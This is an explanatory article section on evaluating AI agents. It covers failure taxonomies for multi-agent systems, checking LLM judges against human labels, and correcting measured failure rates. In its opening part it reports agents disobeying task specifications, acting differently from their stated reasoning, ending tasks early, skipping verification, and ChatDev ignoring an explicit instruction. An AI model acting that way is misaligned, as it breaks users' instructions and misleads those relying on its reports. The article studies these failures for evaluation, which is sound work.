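In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read traces and then automated their classification. They studied systems in which several language-model agents work together, such as ChatDev, where the agents play different roles in a software company. Six expert annotators used open coding on more than 150 traces from five systems until they reached saturation. Across the wider collection, the traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent over 20 hours on the work.

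The researchers then tested whether people could apply the resulting list consistently. Three annotators independently labelled five traces using the first version, with an average kappa of only 0.24. They discussed the disagreements and added, removed, merged, split and reworded failure modes until they agreed. On five new traces, kappa rose to 0.92, and on another five it was 0.84. The paper's headline figure, 0.88, is the average of those last two rounds. Five traces are few for estimating kappa, but the improvement is large. Resolving the disagreements took about ten hours. The annotators also tried the finished list on two systems that had not been used to develop it, and reached a kappa of 0.79.

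The final taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common failure modes in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 42% | Repeating steps (17%); disobeying the task specification (11%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (14%); failing to ask for clarification (12%) |
| Task verification | 21% | Ending too early (8%); missing or incomplete verification (7%) |

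To label more traces, Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some examples. They compared its labels with the human labels for the five traces in the third round.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 94% |
| Share of human-labelled failures that the model found | 62% | 77% |
| Share of the model's reported failures that were correct | 68% | 83% |
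| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Examples evidently helped, which supports including them in the shop's prompt. The 94% accuracy overstates how well o1 detects failures, because most failure modes are absent from any given trace. Judging from the reported figures, a failure was present in only about 16% of the decisions, so a model that always answered "absent" would have been about 84% accurate. Even with examples, o1 missed nearly a quarter of the failures. The researchers considered o1 reliable enough to label the rest of a collection of more than 200 traces, so the percentages for the three groups depend partly on its labels.

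Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix some of the failures. Clearer descriptions of the agents' roles raised ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. Separately, adding a check of each program against the task's overall aims raised it by 15.6 points. The researchers could compare failures before and after a change to see which failure modes had become less common and whether others had increased. The shop's second count of early announcements serves the same purpose.

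An example in the paper shows why failures need to be counted again after a correction. The researchers asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a daily word-guessing game, and it wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. They then explicitly asked for a new random word each day and no fixed list. ChatDev still used a fixed list, and the new program had additional errors.

### Does a rare "other" mean a complete taxonomy?

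Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their taxonomy covers every failure. They deliberately left out inefficiency, although they saw a lot of it. In one trace, two agents exchanged ten rounds of messages to retrieve ten songs from a playlist one at a time, when a single request could have retrieved them all.

Later work has found at least one case that doesn't fit the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues neatly. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a group of agents seeking consensus on a forecast anchored on a midpoint. The paper found no single entry that matched this well, so it chose 2.4 as the closest and described that entry as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target. But in the original list, 2.4 is withholding information from another agent. A reader who has to choose from a fixed list can stretch a category to cover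 something new.

Coverage also depends on which traces people used to build the taxonomy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) bases its taxonomy on runs that ended with a wrong answer. It acknowledges that this can miss problems in successful runs and calls for further validation in deployed systems.

*COCOABENCH* (2026) suggests that a short list of failure modes can be nearly complete. The benchmark has 153 tasks that combine vision, web search and coding. The researchers analysed many runs and defined nine failure modes, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 712 failed runs by six models. The classifier could answer "other" and add a short description, but it did so in fewer than 0.5% of the runs, or at most three.

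The instructions probably account for much of this. The classifier had to use "other" only "when truly nothing fits", apply a category even if it matched only partially, and err on the side of including categories. It could assign several categories to each run and had to return only the codes, without reasoning. Under these rules, a new kind of failure that partly resembles an existing one should go into the existing category.

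Some of the categories are also very broad. "Incorrect reasoning" covers both solving the wrong problem and choosing a bad strategy. In one example, an agent found the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle but carried it out in a session that already contained its practice moves, so it received the wrong validation code. *COCOABENCH* classifies this as incorrect reasoning, which is defensible. But an engineer would learn more from a failure mode called "doesn't reset the environment before the final attempt", which the classifier was unlikely to suggest.

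The classifier also lacked visual evidence. The researchers had removed all screenshots from the traces, even though 29% of the failure labels concerned visual problems. The classifier could infer some of these problems from the agent's actions and the expected answer, but it could not detect a new failure that was visible only in the images.

*COCOABENCH* reports no comparison between these labels and human ones, though its examples suggest that one would be useful. Two of them appear to describe the same dashboard task, in which an agent answered "May, 26.0%". One example treats this as the correct answer to the first half of the question and attributes the failure to omitting the second half. The other lists the correct answer as "March, 15.3%" and attributes the failure to not looking at the image.

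The low rate of "other" is therefore weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete. The taxonomy may well cover most failures on these 153 tasks, since the researchers built it from runs on the same tasks, but the classifier would probably have produced a low rate even if the taxonomy lacked several failure modes.

People could read a random sample of the failed runs without the list, then check whether their notes fit the nine categories. To confirm with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of failures fall outside the categories, they would need to read more than half of the 712 runs without finding an exception. A quicker test would be to remove one known category and run the classifier again. *COCOABENCH*, for example, has a category for agents that mistake a website's anti-bot page for the content they wanted. If the classifier put those runs under "incorrect reasoning" once that category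 was gone, it would probably do the same with failures that nobody has named yet.

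## How can we tell whether a judge reproduces the reviewers' judgement?

The shop's handover judge can give a verdict on all 5,000 conversations. Before relying on those verdicts, the manager needs to know how often they match the labels a person would give. The manager can find out by running the judge on traces that a reviewer has already labelled and comparing its verdicts with the reviewer's labels. *AI Evals* exempts from this comparison code that checks a condition directly, such as whether a refund record exists.

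### Splitting the labelled traces

The guide recommends dividing the labelled traces into three sets. Between 10% and 20% supply examples for the judge's prompt. Another 40% to 45% form a development set for comparing versions of the prompt. The rest form a test set, which nobody uses until the judge is finished.

Suppose the manager has labelled 350 traces for missed handovers and splits them into 50 for the prompt, 150 for development and 150 for the test. The test set contains 50 failures and 100 good traces. Only about 9% of conversations have this failure, so the manager had to search for most of those 50 failures.

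The test set has to stay untouched because a team keeps the prompts that do well on the development set, and some of them do well by luck. If twenty prompts would each catch 80% of failures in the long run, and their errors were unrelated, the best of them would probably catch about 45 of 50 development failures, or 90%. The team would choose that prompt, but it would still catch only 80% in the long run. Real prompts tend to fail on the same traces, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it grows with every round of changes.

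Automatically tuning a grader's prompt can move its scores further from experts' scores. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used a program called DSPy to rewrite graders' prompts so that the graders did better on synthetic examples. They then compared the graders with experts on real material. The tuned prompts had larger errors than the plain rubric in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, though often by very little. In one of the worst cases, GPT-4.1 mini's average error on school essays rose from 13% of the scoring scale to 32%. The researchers suspect that the prompts had overfitted to the synthetic examples.

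*AI Evals* advises teams to read some of the disagreements between the judge and the reviewers before tuning the judge automatically. If the judge never received the handover log, or the reviewer mislabelled a trace, rewording the prompt won't help. If the judge does much worse on the test set than in development, the team may have overfitted the judge, although small sets also differ by chance. If the team then changes the judge again, it needs a new test set for the final check, because the old one has influenced the judge.

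### Why raw agreement misleads

On the test set, the handover judge produces these results. For simplicity, it never answers "unknown".

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed handover | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good trace | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The true negative rate is the share of good traces that it passes, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The remaining 5% of good traces are false alarms.

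Raw agreement averages these two rates, weighted by how common failures are. If 10% of outputs fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewer 90% of the time but has a true positive rate of zero. In the shop's live traffic, such a judge would agree with the manager on 91% of conversations, and the real handover judge would agree on about 94%. The gap is only three percentage points, although the handover judge finds four failures in five and the other finds none. Cohen's kappa would expose the useless judge, but a single number can't show whether a judge misses failures or raises false alarms.

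How high the two rates need to be depends on what the shop does with the verdicts. If a person reads every flagged conversation, a 5% false alarm rate wastes some reading time. If the judge could interrupt a live conversation and transfer the customer to a person, the same rate would mean needlessly transferring one good conversation in twenty. A stricter judge usually catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, so the manager should track both rates through every revision.

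The true positive rate also depends on how the manager found the failures. If the manager searched for customers who wrote "let me talk to a human", the 50 test failures may be easier to detect than those in ordinary traffic, and 80% would then be an overestimate. Both the failures and the good traces in the test set need to resemble those in live traffic.

### From flags to a failure rate

The manager now runs the judge on all 5,000 conversations, and it flags 600, or 12%. This 12% is not the failure rate, because some flags are false alarms and some failures go unflagged.

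Let *P* be the true failure rate. The judge flags 80% of the failures and 5% of everything else, so the share it flags should be

0.80 × *P* + 0.05 × (1 − *P*) = 0.12

Solving for *P* gives the corrected rate:

failure rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (true positive rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.093, or 9.3%

Applied to the 5,000 conversations, this gives the following estimates.

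| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed handover | 373 | 93 | 466 |
| Good conversation | 227 | 4,307 | 4,534 |
| Total | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 |

About 38% of the flags on live traffic are wrong, compared with 5 of 45 (11%) in the test set. The share is higher because failures made up a third of the test set but make up less than a tenth of live traffic, so there are far more good conversations for the judge to flag wrongly for each failure, even though the judge itself is no worse. If only 1% of conversations had a missed handover, the same judge would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag about 248.

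Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Two recent papers apply it to model judges: Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Both use "positive" to mean that an output is correct. Their "sensitivity" is therefore the true negative rate here, 95%, and the "specificity" in Lee and colleagues' paper is the true positive rate, 80%. With their convention, the judge accepts 88% of conversations, and the formula gives the share that are correct:

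(0.88 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.907, or 90.7%

The remaining 9.3% is the same failure rate as before.

Without the correction, the handover judge's flagged share is too high when fewer than 20% of conversations fail and too low when more than 20% do. Improvements also look smaller than they are. If the shop halved its missed handovers, the flagged share would fall only from 12% to about 8.5%, and it would still be 5% if the agent missed none.

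Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that passed 90% of good outputs and caught 70% of bad ones. At most failure rates, the 95% confidence intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, because they were centred on the wrong value and the large number of verdicts made them narrow. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

The formula works only if the judge flags failures at a higher rate than good outputs. If the two rates are close, the denominator is close to zero and the result is mostly noise.

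### How precise is the corrected rate?

Three measured numbers go into the formula, and each has some sampling error. Write *F* for the flagged share among *n* conversations, *T* for the true positive rate on *m*₁ test failures, and *A* for the false alarm rate on *m*₂ good test traces. The approximate 95% margin is then

1.96 × √[ *F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + *P*²*T*(1 − *T*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *P*)²*A*(1 − *A*)/*m*₂ ] / (*T* − *A*)

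For the handover judge, the three terms under the square root are as follows.

| Source of error | Measured on | Term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, 12% | 5,000 conversations | 0.000021 | 5% |
| True positive rate, 80% | 50 failures | 0.000028 | 6% |
| False alarm rate, 5% | 100 good traces | 0.000391 | 89% |

They add up to 0.00044, which has a square root of 0.021. Dividing by 0.75 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the failure rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%.

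Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected failure rate comes from the false alarm rate, because it applies to more than 4,500 good conversations, while the true positive rate applies to fewer than 500 failures. Five false alarms in 100 traces are compatible with a long-run rate from about 2% to 11%. The corrected failure rate would be 12.8% if the false alarm rate were 2%, but 1.4% if it were 11%, because false alarms would then account for nearly all the flags.

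The simple margin is a little rough with so few errors to count. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. For the shop, this moves the interval to about 2% to 14%.

Labelling more good traces would narrow the margin of error, but running the judge on more conversations would hardly change it, since the 5,000 verdicts contribute only 5% of the variance. With 1,000 labelled good traces and the same error rates, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. By the same formula, the best split of a fixed number of labels for this judge is about five good traces for every failure. *AI Evals* recommends 30 to 50 of each in the test set, which suits a team that wants to see what kinds of mistake the judge makes but is less efficient for estimating how often a rare failure occurs.

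### Is the judge better than more reading?

If the manager read 100 random conversations and found a similar failure rate, the margin would be about 5.7 points, nearly the same as the judge's. The judge's estimate used 150 test labels, in addition to the 200 traces for the prompt and development. Reading 150 random conversations would have given a margin of about 4.7 points. If the shop only wants to know how often the agent misses a handover this month, it should read random conversations rather than build a judge.

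The judge is much better at finding missed handovers. Someone who reads the 600 conversations it flagged will find about 373, compared with about 56 in 600 random conversations. The shop can apologise to those customers and study what the conversations have in common. The 93 missed handovers that the judge passed remain hidden, so the shop should not treat the 373 as a complete or typical set.

As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the team can also reuse it without collecting 150 new labels each time, which is particularly useful for comparisons. Suppose the flagged share falls from 12% to 9% in the next 5,000 conversations, after a change to the agent. The estimated failure rate then falls by 0.03 / 0.75, or 4 points. The false alarm rate, which made the original estimate so uncertain, cancels out when the team subtracts one estimate from the other. The margin of error on the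 drop is about 1.7 points, compared with about 7 points for reading 100 random conversations before and after the change. So the shop can be fairly confident that the agent has improved, while still being unsure whether the failure rate started at 5% or 14%.

But the comparison fails if the change to the agent alters how often the judge is wrong. For example, the judge might make more errors if the new agent writes longer messages. Having reviewers label a small set of the new agent's outputs would help detect this.

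### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine verdicts and labels is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures the judge's average error on a random sample and subtracts that error from the judge's overall result, rather than estimating two error rates.

Suppose the manager labels 100 random conversations from the 5,000. In this sample, the judge wrongly flags five good conversations and misses two failures, so it flags three too many. The corrected estimate is 12% minus 3 percentage points, or 9%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. A refined version of this method weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are. With the handover judge's error rates, this would reduce the margin to about 4 points, whereas the same 100 labels without the judge would give a margin of nearly 6.

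This is more efficient because each label both helps to measure the judge's errors and gives direct evidence of how often the agent fails. The correction formula uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, since the manager decided how many failures and good traces to put in the test set.

In return, prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the traffic the shop wants to measure. The manager can't use a test set in which a third of the traces were chosen because they were failures, unless the traces are reweighted. Labels from last month can also mislead if the failure rate has changed. The correction formula still works when the failure rate changes, provided the judge catches the same share of failures and wrongly flags the same share of good traces. When Lee and colleagues simulated this case, with different failure rates in the labelled and unlabelled sets,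 their formula remained accurate but prediction-powered inference became biased.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. This holds for any method of correcting the judge's errors. The proof makes assumptions that favor the judge. Its verdicts are free and unlimited, each output is either right or wrong, and the human labels come from a random sample and are always correct. The result excludes judges that are reliably wrong, since a team could reverse their verdicts.

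A small example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100. In the best case, all ten of the judge's errors are false alarms, so it flags 20 outputs, of which ten are the failures and ten are good. The 80 outputs it passes are all good and add no uncertainty.

The number of labels needed is proportional to the remaining variance. Without the judge, that is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the flagged fifth contributes, and it contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The team needs 0.05/0.09, or 56%, as many labels. As the model and the judge both approach perfection, this figure approaches 50% but never goes below it. In the worst case, the judge's ten errors are the ten failures, so it passes everything and saves no labels.

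The limit does not apply if the judge is right more often than the model, which can happen when checking an output is easier than producing it, as with a sudoku. The handover judge sees the whole conversation and the log after the event, and has to answer only one narrow question. A judge might also have a reference answer or run the code it is grading. But deciding whether a difficult medical answer is correct may take as much knowledge as writing it, in which case a judge weaker than the model has no such advantage.

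With a 9.3% failure rate, the agent handles handovers correctly in about 91% of conversations, and the judge is right about 94% of the time. The judge is therefore just outside the limit and could save at most about 45% of the labels. For a rarer failure, it would have to be much more accurate. If the agent missed only 1% of handovers, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time to be outside the limit. With its present error rates, it would be right about 95% of the time and could save only about 10% of the labels.

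Choi and colleagues tested whether newer models could save labels. They took eight models' answers to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and had each model judge the other seven models' answers. With the correction formula, a judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings. The largest saving was about 31%, when GPT-5.5, a strong model, judged Llama-3.1-8B, a weak one. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images, no pairing saved any labels.

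Their results also show that high raw agreement can mean little. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but about 81% of those answers were correct, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right nearly as often. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would have required four times as many labels as checking random answers directly.

These figures somewhat understate how useful judges are, because they apply to the correction formula, which uses labels less efficiently than the best version of prediction-powered inference. By the same measure, the handover judge would need about 16% more labels than direct reading. The figures are also too favourable to judges in one respect, because Choi and colleagues leave out the effort of finding enough wrong answers to label.

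Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the judges gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, though stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone. The result depends on the task as well as the judge, so the shop has to test its own judge on its own task.

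### Weak spots behind a good average

The handover judge caught 40 of 50 test failures, but the policy covers two situations, and the judge may not handle both equally well. It might have caught 36 of the 38 failures where a customer asked for a person, but only 4 of the 12 where a product had injured someone. It would still have caught 80% overall, despite missing most of the injury cases, which matter most. The manager can check this in a few minutes by sorting the ten missed failures by type.

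*Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives such a breakdown for a judge that compared pairs of outputs from data-analysis systems. Six people independently compared 39 of the same pairs. They reached a majority verdict on 33, and the judge agreed with it on 26 of those (79%).

| Task | Pairs with a human majority | Judge agrees |
|---|---|---|
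| Summarisation | 8 | 8 |
| Translation | 7 | 7 |
| Document revision | 5 | 1 |
| Relevance rating | 4 | 2 |
| Extraction from several columns | 4 | 4 |
| Sentiment rating | 3 | 2 |
| Priority rating | 1 | 1 |
| Urgency | 1 | 1 |

The judge agreed with people on all 15 pairs in summarisation and translation, but on only one of five in document revision. Five pairs is a small sample, but if the judge's seven disagreements had been spread at random across the 33 pairs, at least four would have been in document revision only about 0.4% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for document revision being the worst of eight tasks.

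Xie and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the judge had been inconsistent or unsure, so the 79% is not an estimate of its usual agreement. They used the document-revision task only to check the judge, so the judge's errors on that task did not affect their final results. A team that saw only the 79% might then have used the judge for revisions.

### Good test results, wrong labels at scale

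A judge can also pass its test and then produce many wrong flags in use. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to find six themes in 3,149 emails about whether open-source projects were ready to graduate from a probationary period. Two experts had labelled 120 emails for the test. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are right, ranged from 0.74 to a perfect 1.00 across the themes.

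When the researchers ran the model on the whole collection, it found several themes more often than they expected from the test. One researcher then read 60 flagged emails for each theme. The team also labelled 150 random emails to estimate how common each theme was and how well the model did under normal conditions.

| Theme | Emails that contain it | Flags that were wrong | F1 under normal conditions |
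|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 29% | 20% | 0.83 |
| Community vitality | 21% | 12% | 0.92 |
| Cultural alignment | 11% | 27% | 0.83 |
| Corporate involvement | 9% | 8% | 0.94 |
| Technology and market | 5% | 47% | 0.52 |
| Mentor engagement | 4% | 53% | 0.55 |

The two rarest themes had by far the most wrong flags. Part of the reason is probably the same as for the handover judge. The researchers had added extra examples of the themes to the test set, which left fewer emails that could be wrongly flagged. Rarity can't explain everything, because corporate involvement was also fairly rare and only 8% of its flags were wrong.

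The researchers also changed their standard after reading the flagged emails. They decided that a theme should count only if the writer used it to make a claim about the project, not if the writer was debating whether it mattered. Some flags counted as wrong may therefore have been right under the original rule. This hardly affects the two worst themes, where nearly all the wrong flags were plain misreadings of the definition. The person who checked the flags could also see the model's reasons, which may have made some wrong flags look right.

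As a remedy, the team had GPT-4o check its own flags with a second prompt that described the common errors. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on mentor engagement and from 0.52 to 0.69 on technology and market. The shop could add a similar step for its 600 flagged conversations. The second check can remove false alarms, but it can't recover missed failures and may dismiss some real failures, so the manager would have to measure the error rates of the two steps together.

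Reading a random sample of flags is a quick check. If the manager reads 60 of the 600 and finds that 40 are false alarms, the test set's 5% false alarm rate almost certainly understates the rate in live traffic. Checking for missed failures also requires a random sample of the passed conversations, which has to be larger because failures there are rare.

### One grader, four tasks

The RAND study measured how far graders' scores were from experts' scores on four kinds of task. It expressed the average error as a share of the scoring scale, so an error of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 4 means the grader was off by one point on average. These are the results for two models with a plain rubric and for a small pilot in which three non-experts graded essays and another three graded biology answers.

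| Task | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.10 | 0.13 | not tested |
| Specialist biology answers | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Agents ordering DNA sequences | 0.04 | 0.06 | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that a simple rubric works well and that their best grader did at least as well as the non-experts, for less than a thousandth of the cost. That is a fair summary for GPT-4.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error over the four tasks, 0.15, also looks respectable, but its accuracy depended on the task. It did slightly better than the non-experts on essays, but its error on specialist biology was nearly twice as high, and higher than that of people who had taken at most introductory biology in college. A team that tested this grader on essays and then used it for biology would have greatly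 overestimated its accuracy.

The errors are not perfectly comparable between tasks. If experts give nearly every output a similar score, a grader can have a low error without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones, much as the judge that passes everything has high agreement. The models are also old, and stronger ones may have closed the gap in biology. The evidence supports testing a judge on the material it will grade, but it doesn't show where today's judges are weak.

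### When the reviewers disagree

So far we have treated the manager's labels as correct, but reviewers make mistakes, and even a small number can make a good judge look bad. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the real failures and wrongly fail 2% of good conversations. If 9.3% of conversations are real failures, about 18% of those the reviewers label as failures are actually good. A perfect judge would pass these, so its measured true positive rate would be 82%. The handover judge's 80% might partly reflect errors in the labels.

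Choi and colleagues show that a team can correct for reviewers' mistakes in the same way as for a judge's, if it knows how often the reviewers are wrong. Measuring this requires a set of traces that people have examined more carefully, for example by having several experts label each one and discuss their differences. Without such a set, one label per trace isn't enough to separate the agent's failures from the reviewers' mistakes.

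A second person's agreement with the manager gives a realistic target for the judge. The colleague who also labelled the manager's original 100 traces flagged 26 of the manager's 34 failures (76%) and passed 62 of the 66 good traces (94%). Those labels covered every kind of failure, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the handover judge's. But if a colleague with the same written definition reaches only 76% and 94%, a judge that flags 80% of failures and passes 95% of good traces may already be about as close to the manager as the definition allows. The team would probably gain more by clarifying the definition than by rewriting the prompt.

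In Xie and colleagues' study, for example, the judge agreed with an individual reviewer 60% of the time on average, while two reviewers agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This suggests that making the judge match one reviewer more closely would partly mean copying that person's quirks. It doesn't prove that the judge was better than the reviewers, since the judge could have shared some of their biases.

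The shop should settle disagreements over unclear rules before it tests the judge. It should also mark which traces in the test set remained in dispute, so that it can report the judge's error rates separately for clear and disputed traces. Leaving out the disputed traces would make the judge look better than it is, because live traffic contains difficult cases too.

If the manager and the complaints staff want different things, averaging their labels would produce a standard that neither holds. The shop can choose one standard, or calculate the failure rate under both and report the difference.

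The manager should also be careful about correcting labels after seeing the judge's verdicts. Some disagreements are the reviewer's mistake, as Dunivin and colleagues found with experts who had overlooked parts of long emails. But if the manager rechecks only the traces where the judge disagreed, every corrected label will improve the judge's score, while mistakes that the manager and the judge share will stay in the data. Also rechecking a random sample of the agreements, preferably with the judge's verdicts hidden, would catch some shared mistakes.

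## Can models do the first reading themselves?

The handover judge looks for a failure that the manager has already described. A model could also read the traces before anyone has described a failure. One good reason to let it is that it can read all 5,000 of the shop's conversations. The manager would need 50 hours to do that, at 36 seconds per trace, and therefore read only 100, which is too few to catch rare failures reliably.

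On some tasks, models also judge better than people. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right. Several of its answers had first been marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

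The manager did three jobs in the first reading: finding failures in individual traces, grouping them into failure modes, and deciding which modes deserved a check. A model can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another, and most experiments test only one or two.

### Finding failures in a trace

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, tested whether models explain failures as people do. They collected 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, covering translation, school maths, biomedical questions and other tasks, and wrote down what was wrong with each. They then gave models the request, the output and the correct answer, and asked them to name the most important issue. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether each model's explanation matched the researchers' own.

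GPT-4o's explanation matched the person's in 66% of cases, and the best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, reached 69%. Some mistakes were illogical. In one dataset, an answer passed only if it contained the reference answer word for word. One output failed because it gave a name in English while the reference was in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the output, but extra text can't stop an answer from containing a phrase. In another case, the question was ambiguous and both the output and the reference were right. GPT-4o's explanation was only that the output lacked the required term, so a developer who relied on it would have tried to fix a correct answer instead of the test.

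The 66% is probably a little too low, because Claude sometimes rejected a correct explanation. For example, a person noted that an output had stopped at its length limit, while GPT-4o described the answer as incomplete. Both descriptions were correct, although the person's is more useful to whoever has to fix the problem.

In other ways, the test was easier than reading the shop's log. Every output had already scored badly, so the models didn't have to detect that something was wrong. They could also see the correct answer, and the researchers had left out outputs with several issues. A model that reads the refund agent's conversations would have none of these advantages.

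Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges detect failures at all. They used runs of research agents, which search for information and write long reports with sources. In each of 472 cases, a model changed one step or passage to introduce a particular failure, and two people checked that the failure was there. A judge then scored the original and altered versions separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

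The best judges succeeded in 45.7% of cases with faulty reasoning, 54.5% with faulty tool use and 47.5% with a faulty report. These figures are close to 50%, but the judges weren't necessarily choosing at random, because a tie counted as a miss. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning cases, which would be almost impossible if it picked winners at random, so it must have given most pairs the same score. A judge might also detect a small fault in a long run and still give both versions a 4, so the test probably understates how many faults judges detect.

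GPT-5.4 caught 91% of structural errors in tool use but only 37% of the errors that Wang and colleagues class as "groundedness". Judges in general were poor at verifying evidence. They did better when they scored one step or passage at a time.

| Judge | Reasoning: whole run | Reasoning: step by step | Report: whole | Report: passage by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
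| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

The same thing happened on Mohammadi's refund desk, where a small model found far more faults once it had to check every step. But some failures are visible only in the whole run. Judges that saw everything at once were better at detecting when a report had drifted from the question. Catching the second questions that the shop ignored also requires the whole conversation, since a judge has to compare what the customer asked at the start with how the conversation ended.

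The best current models are stronger than any in these two studies, and practitioners' impressions have changed too. In *How to Master AI Evals*, an interview that appears to date from 2025, Shankar describes giving ChatGPT a flawed trace in class and asking whether the assistant was correct, to which ChatGPT says yes. In September 2026, Husain and Isaac Flath tried a new Anthropic tool that reads traces and builds evaluations, using conversations from an apartment-letting assistant. It found problems with formatting, voice calls and handovers to staff, and Husain called it the best he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in a single pass. Neither account includes a count of the failures the model missed.

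### Grouping failures into failure modes

Chirkova and colleagues also had people and models sort the failures into groups. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of failures belongs together, corrected for chance. A value of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. These are GPT-4o's results on six of the datasets.

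| Task | Failures explained correctly | Agreement on groups |
|---|---|---|
| Turning pizza orders into structured data | 94% | 0.41 |
| School maths | 88% | 0.04 |
| Removing toxic language | 78% | 0.36 |
| Translation | 66% | 0.10 |
| Following instructions | 56% | 0.09 |
| Questions from a lifestyle forum | 19% | 0.00 |

Average agreement across all 12 datasets was only 0.14, partly because GPT-4o was grouping its own explanations, a third of which were wrong. But wrong explanations can't be the main reason in school maths, where GPT-4o explained 15 of 17 failures correctly and still produced groups that barely resembled the person's.

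GPT-4o could sort failures when the groups were clear. In another test, the researchers listed issues, had GPT-4o describe each one in many ways, and asked it to sort the descriptions. Agreement rose to 0.73. So the difficulty with real failures seems to be deciding where one group ends and the next begins. With the pizza orders, for example, a person kept "Wrong topping" and "Wrong variables" separate, while GPT-4o combined them as "Entity Mislabeling". Two people might also have disagreed about whether to combine them.

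The better grouping depends on what the team will do with it. An August 2025 article on hamel.dev, Husain's website, describes how a model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues". Both concern logging in, but one is a stability problem and the other a speed problem, and they need different fixes. The examples seem invented, but the point is good. A model that knew how the app worked and who fixed which problems could probably separate the two.

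*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks more systematically for where a failure mode ends. Its system starts from benchmark questions, rather than existing traces, and generates new questions whose answers it can check, for instance by running code or searching the web. Some new questions explore other topics, and others are close variants of earlier questions. When the tested model gets a question wrong, another model describes the error, and the system uses the description to group failures by subject and by how the model went wrong. Finally, a model compares failures at the edge of each group with the most similar questions that the tested model got right.

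The shop could apply the same idea to wrong orders by generating requests from customers who have bought one kettle, two different kettles, or two identical kettles on different days, with the correct order known each time. If the agent fails only in the last case, the team can describe the failure much more precisely than "acts on the wrong order".

For the four models with a reported comparison, Huang and colleagues' system found between 10 and 19 groups of failures, while existing benchmarks produced between 2 and 6. This doesn't necessarily mean that the system found several times as many weaknesses, because the number of groups depends on how finely the software divides the failures, and for five models it classed between 32% and 51% of the failures as noise. The system also searches for questions that a model will get wrong, so its error rates can't show how often ordinary users would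 see these failures. It needs questions with definite answers, so it could test whether the refund agent chose the right order, but not whether the agent explained the refund clearly.

### Reading a whole collection of traces

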